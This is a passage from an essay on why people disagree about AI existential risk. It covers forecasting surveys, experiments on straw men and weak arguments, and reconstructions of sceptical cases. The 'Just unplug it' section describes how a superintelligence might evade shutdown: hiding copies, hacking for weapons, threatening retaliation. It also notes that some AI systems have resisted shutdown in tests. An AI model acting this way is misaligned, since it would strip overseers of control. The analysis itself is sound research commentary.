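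The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer estimates from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These figures are not comparable with the 5% from 2023, because most of humanity could survive such a catastrophe and people could lose power permanently without anybody dying.

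The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts gave this a 62% chance, and superforecasters, who have proven records of accurate prediction, gave it 70%. The general public gave it 35%. On this question, the public thought disaster less likely than the forecasters did, contrary to what one would expect if ordinary people were panicking about AI and forecasters were not.

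Another survey of the panel suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor are not outliers in comparing AI to electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports where panellists expect AI to stand by 2040 on a scale of technological importance. Experts gave the highest probability, 35%, to the level of electricity. They gave 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level of the rise of humans, for a total of 35% on something bigger than electricity, so neither expectation is fringe among these experts.

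### Which arguments each side uses

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) examines the arguments about AI that guests chose to make on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in episodes up to March 2026. A survey, by contrast, can ask only about arguments its designers thought of. Language models broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and supporting premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196. On existential risk, the models identified 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

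Neither side had a representative argument among these speakers, if "representative" means that most people on a side use it. The most common pessimistic argument, that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, appeared in 14 chains from 12 speakers. The most common optimistic argument, that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, appeared in ten chains from ten speakers. LeCun's argument that machines lack evolved drives because people design them appeared in six chains. These counts depend on how finely the models divided the arguments. The models sorted fewer than 200 conclusions into 70 mechanisms, and a coarser sorting would have made the leading arguments look more popular.

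Across all AI risk topics, 76% of conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Anyone who summarizes such an argument has to supply the missing premise. An opponent may supply a foolish one, producing a straw man, while an admirer may supply a better one than the speaker had in mind, producing an iron man. Both could cite the transcript in their defense, because nothing in it contradicts them.

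Koçak and colleagues then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning diverged. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. In 18% of the pairings, the models classified the "optimistic" and "pessimistic" conclusions as compatible with each other.

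Podcast hosts pick guests from both sides who talk well and have something striking to say, so the catalogue may overstate how much vivid arguments matter. It is still a better guide to each side's views than quotations chosen by an opponent, because the researchers did not select arguments for being weak.

### Four months of argument

If people disagreed about AI mainly because they had heard bad versions of each other's arguments, a long exchange of good arguments should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a tournament between June and October 2022. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to share their most persuasive arguments.

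*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, International Journal of Forecasting, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. The largest gap was over AI. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of that risk would be. This mistake could lead to false accusations of nutpicking, because someone who thinks most informed people share their alarm will see an ordinary sceptic as unusual, and will assume that a critic who quotes the sceptic deliberately picked an unusual person.

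Karger and colleagues think participants may have been looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, particularly on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. A more charitable explanation is that these participants think AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people, and so expect little to happen at first and a great deal later.

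The participants' forecasting records so far do not show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress on at least one question. Experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

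### Eleven sceptics and eleven of the concerned

Some readers of the tournament's results thought it had not been a fair test. Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months' discussion among a dozen other topics would not be enough to absorb them. The institute responded with a smaller, more intensive study, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal *Risk Analysis* carried an article on the work in December 2025.

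This study was an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, held in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The researchers expected the 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well, to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. The institute paid everyone by the hour. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

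At the end, the researchers asked everybody to name the best three arguments on each side. They concluded that both groups understood each other well, and the lists do mostly match. Both groups listed the difficulty of killing every human, the lack of real-world evidence, the speed of AI progress, and instrumental convergence. But there were some differences:

- The sceptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. The concerned group's summary of their case has no separate point about this.
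- The sceptics also said that nobody has enough evidence that AIs would want to harm large numbers of people. This is missing from the concerned group's summary too.
- The concerned group's own list began with the point that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post about the study noticed that the sceptics had left this out, although the report quotes just one concerned participant as making it.
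- The sceptics were much more likely to say that one of the best arguments for concern was caution about terrible outcomes even if they are improbable. People who put the risk at 20% have little need for that argument.

The omission about timing is the most serious, because timing explained much of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically valuable mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. "Very bad" covered extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being, so the 30% is not the sceptics' estimate for extinction alone.

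Several sceptics did not regard their own estimates as reassuring. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A critic who said this group thinks AI is harmless would be wrong about most of what they believe. Luisa Rodriguez seems to have had a similar picture before her podcast interview with Karger, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). She remarks there that people who are not worried about AI often seem to believe that somebody will handle safety properly, and is struck that these sceptics mainly expected things to take longer to go wrong. The sceptics also argued that people would probably solve the control problem, so her earlier impression was incomplete rather than false.

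The two groups were still far apart afterwards. The median sceptic's estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. If each of the six had been equally likely to move either way, all six would have lowered their estimates only once in 64 times. However, three of the six said they had changed their minds because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something resembling a sceptic's argument, about how often other species had died out after humans arose.

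The participants agreed on some evidence that would change their views. The best example was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez that the sceptics put the chance of such a finding at about 1%, and that it would raise their estimated risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Without such a finding, the concerned group would worry less.

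Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of later putting it at 1%, since a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%. People with very low estimates must therefore expect to keep them, however open-minded they are.

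The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, while the concerned group gave more weight to arguments with several steps. This difference makes it hard to tell whether a critic has picked a weak argument. The concerned group could consider a theoretical case for instrumental convergence the best argument available, while the sceptics could consider it hardly an argument at all.

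### Whether good arguments change minds

These studies can be read as showing that the two sides still disagree after fair exposure to the best arguments. If so, informed opponents would go on disagreeing even if everybody stopped weak-manning. Karger takes roughly this view. In a discussion on Rodriguez and Harris's podcast about whether the participants needed more time, Karger said there was no evidence that they would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

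Research on other adversarial collaborations has had similar findings. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars, mostly adversaries and a few neutral arbiters, from 13 projects in which rivals had designed a study together. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. One participant said people rarely change their minds and "just open them a little wider". Nobody said the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough.

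These scholars had an advantage over people arguing about AI because they could run experiments. If joint experiments seldom convert anyone, two months of discussing the year 2100 probably won't either. But Isch and colleagues heard only from people whose projects were published or close to it, so their figures don't show what happens when a collaboration breaks down.

A commenter on the institute's forum post went further and treated the sceptics' reaction as evidence against the concerned. The commenter argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade smart people with good predictive records is probably wrong too. Another commenter suggested that the concerned need complicated arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, whereas a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has ever happened. The first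 commenter agreed but did not think this made the concerned any more likely to be right. One weakness in the first commenter's inference is that the sceptics' arguments also failed to persuade most of the concerned, and the tournament's two groups have been about equally accurate so far.

The other reading is that the exercises were too small or too unusual to show much. The researchers chose 22 people who disagreed strongly and could explain why. Such people have usually heard the main objections and found answers to them, so they are among the least likely to change their minds. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants, and a different set might have argued differently. The sceptics read a series of essays on the case for AI risk and questioned experts on the subject in three sessions, while the concerned group had no equivalent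 programme of sceptical reading. The study therefore tested the sceptics' response to the other side's best case more thoroughly than it tested the reverse.

The first reading is more convincing for people who already know the debate. The two sides stayed far apart in a tournament with 169 participants and again in a study designed to correct the tournament's faults. Events seem to be what changes their minds. Three people in the concerned group lowered their estimates because of political news, and the sceptics asked for demonstrations. Over the nine months to May 2026, experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both raised their expectations of how much AI will matter, and the gap between them halved, though the question was about AI's importance and not its danger.

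But most people who read an attack on a weak argument do not already know the debate, and they may react differently. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, then answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

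The event lasted about an hour, whereas the median concerned participant in the institute's study spent 31 hours on it and the median sceptic spent 80. It was not a neutral test, because the main speaker helped write the paper and the audience had chosen to attend. The audience's median estimate was around 50% before the event, ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023, although Kestin and Soares had asked them to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares also did not test how a similar audience would respond to an hour with a sceptic, so the newcomers might have moved just as readily in the other direction.

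## Experiments: how weak and misstated arguments affect an audience

The newcomers who changed their minds at the Harvard event had heard Soares make his own case. People who learn about a side from its critics hear something different, and experiments by psychologists and linguists give some idea of how they react. Much of this research is about straw men. Other experiments test what happens when an advocate mixes poor arguments with a good one, or when people see an attack on their beliefs rebutted before they meet a stronger attack. None of the experiments used arguments about AI, and many used topics that few people feel strongly about, such as a railway line or a swimming pool.

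### Audiences and straw men

In an early experiment, George Bizer, Shirel Kozak and Leigh Ann Holterman (2009) asked people to choose between two invented candidates for public office. One candidate's statement contained a straw man for some participants but not for others. The researchers also told some participants that the election was in their own state and others that it was in a distant one. According to Younis's *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (2026), the straw man made no difference across the whole sample. It helped the candidate among people who thought the election was in a distant state, but not among those who thought it was in their own.

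Bizer and colleagues concluded that a straw man works best on people who are not reading carefully. Younis adds that the technique worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly, although another summary of the same research gives the opposite result. If inattention explains the effect, a straw man about AI risk should work better on someone skimming a newspaper than on a regular reader of LessWrong.

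Later experiments found that people who use straw men lose support. *What makes a straw man acceptable?* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019) tested how the wording of a straw man in French affects readers. Readers accepted a straw man more easily when it distorted the original speaker's reason rather than the conclusion. They also accepted it more easily when it followed the previous sentence with no linking word than when *puisque* (roughly "since") marked it as the other person's view, and when it stayed close to what the speaker had explicitly said. If a speaker says that having a child is a heavy financial burden, for example, "having a child means financial ruin" is easier to accept than "it's only about the money".

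In further experiments with similar dialogues, each with about 40 participants, people agreed less with a person who used a straw man than with one who represented the opponent fairly. The difference was 0.7 to 1 point on a six-point scale. Agreement with the opponent also fell in two of the four experiments, but only by about 0.2 points.

Readers can rate a straw man lower without explaining what is wrong with it. Schumann (2022), in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, found that participants easily noticed that the speaker disagreed with the opponent, but they could notice this without spotting the distortion. Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, asked 20 left-leaning people to read 30 political exchanges, rate the quality of each argument from 1 to 10, and explain their ratings in an interview. The participants rated straw men 0.85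 points lower than other replies on average, but pointed out the misrepresentation less than half the time. Some may have noticed it and not mentioned it, since the interviewer never asked about it directly.

The participants' politics affected their ratings much more than the straw men did, even though the researchers had told them to ignore their own opinions. They rated left-wing replies 3.66 points higher than right-wing ones. Left-wing straw men averaged 6.01, while right-wing replies with no straw man averaged 3.12. A writer who misstates an opponent's view to a friendly audience may therefore be received better than an opponent who argues fairly. However, the sample was tiny and came from one side of politics, and the straw men and the fair replies were about different topics, which could account for some of the 0.85-point difference between their ratings.

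Younis's own three experiments were larger, with 200 English speakers in each, and Younis registered the predictions in advance. Participants read six exchanges about where to donate money. Speaker A gave two reasons for choosing one charity, and speaker B then recommended another. B began by restating A's reasons accurately, misrepresenting them, or skipping them. B's argument for the other charity was the same in all three versions, so any difference in the ratings had to come from how B treated A's reasons.

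The table shows the average ratings of B, all on seven-point scales. In the last row, higher numbers mean a stronger preference for B's charity.

| | No restatement | Accurate restatement | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthiness** | 4.72 | 4.76 | 4.37 |
| **Reasonableness** | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.08 |
| **Persuasiveness** | 4.12 | 4.29 | 4.15 |
| **Choice of charity** | 3.57 | 3.68 | 3.69 |

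Participants thought B less trustworthy and less reasonable after a misrepresentation, but no less persuasive. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment could have missed a small effect on persuasion, but probably not one much bigger than a quarter of a point in either direction. Younis suggests that participants judged B's conduct separately from B's reasons, which had not changed. The loss of trust might still matter later, when B makes a claim that people cannot check.

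B gained no clear advantage from restating A's reasons accurately rather than ignoring them. This result doesn't support the advice of Anatol Rapoport and Daniel Dennett to restate an opponent's view fairly before criticising it, but they mainly hoped to win over the opponent, and Younis's participants were bystanders. B also never rebutted the reasons after restating them. Earlier research found that messages that mention opposing arguments are more persuasive and credible than one-sided messages only when they also refute those arguments. The restatements also may not have been very accurate, since 81 people in a preliminary test rated them only 4.88 out of seven for accuracy, compared with 2.54 for the misrepresentations.

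Younis tested misrepresentation without the refutation that normally follows it in a straw man, because B never attacked the distorted version. A critic who distorts an argument and then refutes the distorted version could persuade more people, or annoy more of them.

### Mixing poor arguments with a good one

Mara put her remark about cleverer species in the same essay as her argument about unverifiable goals. Tom exploited the remark, but it could have hurt her even if he had never written his column. Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, tested whether weak arguments make a strong one more or less persuasive. A weak argument should help a little if readers add arguments together, but do harm if they average them.

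Their first experiment, Study 1a, used an invented Facebook post by a local politician who wanted to renovate a cultural centre. The strong argument was that new heating and insulation would cut energy use and pollution. The weak ones were that the renovation would add a window, improve the lighting in the foyer and replace some broken tiles. On a five-point scale, support averaged 3.88 among people who read only the strong argument, 3.49 among those who read only the weak ones, and 4.22 among those who read all four. If readers of all four had averaged the arguments, their support would have fallen between 3.49 and 3.88, so they seem to have added the arguments together.

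Study 1b found the opposite. A politician's strong argument for rebuilding a railway line was that it would save passengers 30 minutes. The weak arguments were that the route would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration. Support averaged 3.75 with the strong argument alone, 2.70 with the weak ones alone, and 3.47 with all four. A weighted average would give the combined figure if the strong argument counted for about 73% and the three weak ones for the rest.

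Obermaier and Koch attribute this result to the arguments about the cultural centre, which they say were not weak enough. Participants rated them closer in strength to the strong argument than the railway arguments were. They then ran two more experiments with arguments they had tested on students beforehand. Study 2 was about renovating a swimming pool, and its weak arguments included removing scratches from tiles. Study 3 advertised a full-body health check to young adults. Some read the strong argument that it could detect heart disease early, along with three weak ones: a free video about cholesterol, a look at life in a hospital and a break from their routine. Others read the same strong argument with three moderate ones, such as savings for the health system.

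| Experiment | Participants | Average strength of the added arguments (out of 5) | Support with the strong argument alone | Support with the added arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cultural centre (1a)** | 153 | 3.21 | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| **Railway line (1b)** | 172 | 2.82 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| **Swimming pool (2)** | 118 | 2.27 | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| **Health check, weak additions (3)** | 123 in all | 1.58 | 3.56 | 3.11 |
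| **Health check, moderate additions (3)** | 123 in all | 3.35 | 3.56 | 4.07 |

Added arguments helped when people rated them above 3, the midpoint of the scale, and hurt when they rated them lower. The individual results are not very certain. If weak arguments made no difference, a gap as large as the railway experiment's would appear by chance about 8% of the time. But three experiments on different subjects all found a fall. Participants always read the weak arguments first, which could have made the strong one look better by contrast, so a different order might produce a bigger fall.

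The dividing line may not always be at the midpoint. In *"Top 10" reasons*, Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) studied lists that government agencies and a non-profit had written to persuade people to stop smoking, vote or exercise. Across four studies, including mildly strong reasons beside the strong ones made the lists less persuasive. Obermaier and Koch's moderate arguments had the opposite effect. "Mildly strong" and "moderate" may describe different levels of strength, or ten reasons may affect readers differently from four. The lists came from professionals who were trying to be as persuasive as possible, so even careful advocates can include too much.

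Averaging can be a sensible way to judge a case. *Biased information as anti-information* treats each argument as a random draw from all the arguments for a belief, so a below-average one lowers the reader's estimate of the rest. The conclusion changes if somebody has selected the arguments. An advocate who has room for four reasons and uses three on curves, noise and vibration has probably run out of good ones. A hostile critic's choice of a bad argument is much weaker evidence about the others, as the calculation with twenty arguments showed. Readers who average in both cases will be too harsh on a side they know only from its critics.

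These findings suggest that a side would do better if its allies kept their worst arguments to themselves, but in Obermaier and Koch's experiments a single speaker made all the arguments. Mara's allies write separately, and readers may judge each writer individually instead of forming one impression of "the doomers". If readers do combine them, a thoughtful sceptic would also lose support whenever another sceptic claimed that language models cannot add. Obermaier and Koch also deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and they suggest that people who care about an issue might find the same weak arguments fairly strong.

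Dolan (2026), in *The psychology of paradoxical thinking*, reports a study in which participants who read absurdly enthusiastic arguments for prostitution tended to become less favourable towards it. An extreme post in support of pausing AI could likewise make an undecided reader less favourable towards a pause, whether an ally shares it out of enthusiasm or an opponent shares it as a warning.

Bad arguments can also energise people who already agree with the conclusion. Scientific American's *Winning Hearts with Weak Arguments* describes an experiment in which supporters of President Obama read either solid arguments for re-electing him or flimsy ones, including one about his eye movements. Those who read the flimsy arguments were more willing to make phone calls for the campaign and to try to persuade others, apparently because they felt they could do better. According to the British Psychological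 Society, this happened only among supporters who doubted their debating skills. A related study, about a plan to make a school cafeteria vegetarian, found the effect only in opponents of the plan who were initially unsure of their attitude. The Obama supporters also reported only what they were willing to do, which is easier than making the calls.

The railway experiment comes closest to showing what happens when an audience hears only a side's weak arguments. Support was more than a point lower among people who read only the weak arguments than among people who read only the strong argument. People who read a weak-man argument are in a similar position, except that they also read a rebuttal. But Obermaier and Koch had no group that read no arguments, so the weak arguments may have raised support slightly, lowered it or had no effect.

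### Inoculation

In *The Cowpox of Doubt* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Alexander claims that watching a terrible argument lose makes people resist better ones later. He compares this to using cowpox, a mild disease, to protect people against smallpox. He also warns that people can stop questioning their own side because they come to see anyone who asks them to keep an open mind as a shill for the other side.

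Psychologists mean something more specific by inoculation. Compton (2018), in *Inoculation and/as doubt*, says it has two parts. The first is threat, making people aware that one of their beliefs is vulnerable so that they want to defend it. The message can do this by warning them of an attack or simply by including some opposing arguments. The second is refuting opposing arguments in advance, which gives people the means to defend the belief.

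William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis began this research in the early 1960s with beliefs that hardly anybody questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth. Some participants read attacks on a belief together with rebuttals, while others read only arguments in its favour. When everybody later read a stronger attack, those who had seen the rebuttals held on to the belief better, even when the attack used arguments that the earlier message had not mentioned. Alexander's claim depends on this last result, because the claim holds only if rebutting one argument protects people against a different one.

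The experiments apply better to people who already have a belief to protect. A committed sceptic who reads LeCun on orangutans may afterwards find it easier to dismiss instrumental convergence. Someone with no opinion about AI has no such belief, although LeCun's reply might give them one. Beliefs about AI also differ from beliefs about toothbrushing because most people with firm views on AI have already heard those views attacked.

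In experiments where people argued against a message that challenged their opinion, those who answered a strong message became more certain of their opinion than those who answered a weak one, though the two groups' opinions were otherwise similar. This seems to limit the effect of weak-manning, since refuting a weak argument should not give anyone much confidence. However, people also became more certain when they only believed that the message was strong. Weak-manning encourages that belief, because readers tend to assume that a critic has answered the best argument available. Tom's readers could therefore become as confident as if he had refuted Mara's main argument. But they would be reading Tom's replies, while the participants in these experiments had to think of their own.

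### Accurate but selective quotation

*Don't Feed The Trolls* points out that a weak man relies on representing an argument accurately. The loss of trust that Younis measured may therefore not apply to weak men, because participants were reacting to a speaker who had got something wrong. Schumann and colleagues found that readers tolerated a straw man more when it stayed close to the speaker's own words. A weak man can use those words exactly, so readers are probably even less likely to object to it.

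Schumann, Seremeta, Younis and their colleagues also showed participants the original argument just before the reply. Newspaper readers seldom see the original first, so they probably penalise even straw men less than these participants did.

The urn game run by Farina and colleagues is closer to weak-manning and nutpicking than the experiments on straw men are. Its receivers allowed too little for the sender's selection, even though they knew from reading the rules that the sender was choosing what to show. Someone reading a column may not think about what the columnist left out, and so may allow for even less. But a reader who dislikes the columnist might allow for too much, which is unlikely to happen in a game with coloured balls.

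A direct test of weak-manning would give all participants the same accurate quotation and the same sound rebuttal. One group would read nothing else, a second would also read a sentence naming the quoted writer's main argument, and a third would also read that argument in full. Everyone would then rate the writer's whole case. If the first group gave much lower ratings than the third, the omission would have misled them. The second group's ratings would show whether a critic can prevent this by naming the main argument.

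Nutpicking needs a different measure because it misleads people about how common a view is. Researchers could show participants ten statements by AI experts, chosen at random or by an opponent, and ask what share of experts believe that people can always switch off a dangerous AI. They could compare the guesses with Field's figure of 35%, which is a rough answer. Participants who trusted the opponent's selection might guess far too high, while those who recognized its bias might overcorrect and guess that almost no expert believes it.

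## Reconstructions: rebuilding a side's best case from hostile summaries

Readers who have seen only Tom's column can find out what he left out by reading Mara's essay. A whole side is harder to check because it has many writers and no single essay. Outsiders also tend to know its arguments in its opponents' words. They can still reconstruct much of its best case from what critics have written, as long as they check the result against something written by someone on that side.

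### How to tell whether a restatement is fair

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport advised people in a dispute to restate each other's position before attacking it, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made this one of his four rules for critics. Younis explains that the restatement should be so clear, vivid and fair that the opponent would find no fault with it. The rule does not ask a critic to strengthen the position, as steelmanning does, though people often confuse the two. Tom could satisfy it by writing that Mara fears systems whose goals nobody can check and thinks the danger grows with their abilities, without having to fix her remark about species.

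Asking an opponent to approve a summary of their view is a good way to test it, but no single person can approve a summary for a whole side. Pinker and Marcus would probably correct the same summary of scepticism in different ways. People can also approve a summary that flatters their reasoning, or reject an accurate one because they dislike how their reasoning looks in plain words.

The economist Bryan Caplan suggested a tougher test on Econlib (2011). Another economist, Paul Krugman, had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, wanted to check this with an "ideological Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human. Caplan would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then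 vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would then try to pass as a libertarian before libertarian readers, and whoever fooled more voters would have shown a better understanding of the other side.

Judges who voted at random would pick the impostor one time in six, so an impostor who drew about 17% of the votes would have seemed as genuine as the average real liberal. The judges need to hold the view being imitated because, as one commenter on Caplan's post suspected, a liberal playing a conservative would fool other liberals more easily than conservatives.

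*Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) describes a libertarian blogger's informal version of the test, in which the blogger imitated a liberal. More readers thought the imitation failed than thought it succeeded. One explanation is that they knew the blogger's real views and were on their guard. Another is that the blogger used little aggressive rhetoric. The second explanation points to a limit of the test. An imitator has to sound typical to pass, which can mean copying a group's tone and its popular mistakes. Someone who wants a side's best case should ask that side's specialists to judge the attempt.

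Caplan also thought that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it properly and still reject it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week collaboration, the sceptics and the concerned could each list most of the other group's main arguments but still disagreed. Caplan's rule therefore counts against both groups' positions and gives no reason to prefer either.

### Six steps

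A reader who wants to meet these standards can work through the following steps:

1. Trace each quotation to its source, and read what comes before and after it.
2. Note what the critic concedes.
3. Find the text that the side itself recommends.
4. Write the argument as premises and a conclusion.
5. Repair a gap only if people who hold the view would repair it in the same way.
6. Ask one of them whether the result is right.

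Concessions are often the most informative part of a hostile summary, because the critic had reason to leave them out. In its reply to Cegłowski, for example, MIRI agreed that nobody should try to program a perfect morality into a machine at the first attempt. Someone who had read only the reply would know from this to look for his argument about engineering mistakes. Remarks about why people like an argument are much less useful. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, but a reader can't tell from that what the essay argues.

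Writing out the premises is important because speakers leave so many of them unstated. It also shows where the argument needs repair, which is where the reader is most likely to start inventing claims.

### "Just unplug it"

"Just unplug it" is an easy target among the sceptics' arguments, and 35% of the experts in Field's survey accepted it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds the remarks behind the claim and rebuilds the argument.

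When asked about the prospect of extinction by AI in 2016, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He suggested that they would then turn the computers off. Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* that it is easy to imagine a "malevolent" Doomsday Computer that controls everything and that nobody can switch off or tamper with, and that the simple answer to this threat is "don't build one".

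Schmidt's proposal works only if people can still switch off a machine that has become dangerous, while Pinker's works before the machine exists. A critic who treats both as "just unplug it" can refute Schmidt's proposal without answering Pinker's.

Swoboda and colleagues also drew on a 2023 magazine article by Blake Richards and others. Richards's group argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and so would want to keep people alive. They said it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that humanity would pass many milestones before reaching one, with a chance to reconsider at each.

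From this material Swoboda and colleagues built what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument:

1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, its development would have to pass several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and keeping or losing the ability to shut it down.
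3. At any checkpoint people reach, they have an opportunity to intervene.

Therefore, people are able to prevent an existential threat from superintelligent AI by making the right decisions at these points.

The conclusion is about what people can do, so a sceptic who thinks the risk is negligible also needs the premise that people will take at least one of these opportunities and succeed. Adding this premise is fair because Schmidt clearly expected people to try to switch the AI off.

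Given that premise, the argument's strength depends on how likely the checkpoints are to all fail together. Suppose people have an even chance of stopping the danger at each of the five. If the chances are independent, people will fail at all five only about 3% of the time. But if a machine clever enough to get past one of the last four could get past them all, people would have only two independent chances, and would fail at both 25% of the time.

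Swoboda and colleagues' main objection is of this kind. They place every checkpoint except the decision to build superintelligence after it arrives, when by definition it greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain, including planning and persuasion. Such a system could make money on financial markets instead of waiting for people to supply its needs. It could use hacking to get weapons it had not been given. It could hide copies of itself, threaten retaliation, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cripple the people trying to stop it. Some AI systems have already resisted shutdown in tests.

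The checkpoint before superintelligence survives this objection, and Swoboda and colleagues call it more promising. It works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone who could build it agrees not to. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. AI systems have acquired abilities their developers did not predict, and methods for looking inside them can give plausible but misleading explanations. When the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, no leading lab stopped.

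They also cite that letter as a practical application of the checkpoints idea. On this reading, campaigners for a pause agree with Pinker that people should not build a Doomsday Computer, but disagree with him about whether people will refrain without being made to.

Their division into before and after is open to question, though. A government could decide today to keep AI away from its nuclear weapons, and a power company could do the same for its control room. Neither has to wait until a superintelligence appears and then outwit it. If people make enough of these decisions early, more than one checkpoint remains.

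Swoboda and colleagues did not aim to describe anyone's actual view. They were "less concerned with exegetic accuracy" and attributed none of the premises to the people they quoted. Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the reconstruction is best read as partly the work of an opponent. It is still far more careful than most hostile summaries, and the group invited others to correct it.

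Schmidt may not be the right person to ask for a correction. In 2023 he said that AI did pose an existential risk, although his worry was people misusing it, not a superintelligence. He could believe that and still trust the off switch. But a critic who quotes the 2016 remark as his current opinion is relying on a view that Schmidt has at least partly revised.

### The case that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote themselves

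Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the sceptics' arguments because hardly anybody had set them out rigorously in academic work. In April 2025, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published a full statement of their own sceptical case, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. Comparing the two shows how close a reconstruction from short remarks can come to a side's own full statement.

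They separate an AI system's capability from its power, by which they mean its ability to change its environment. People who fear superintelligence, they argue, assume that a capable enough system will inevitably gain power, and so put their hopes in alignment, or making its goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing but want to stop them from turning into power. Their reasoning on safety comes to roughly this:

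1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it.
2. Organisations hand over consequential decisions slowly, because a system first has to prove reliable where mistakes are cheap.
3. Engineers can limit what a deployed system is able to do without knowing what goals it has.
4. AI will not be much more capable than people who have AI to help them.

Therefore, people can stay in control of very capable AI without first solving alignment.

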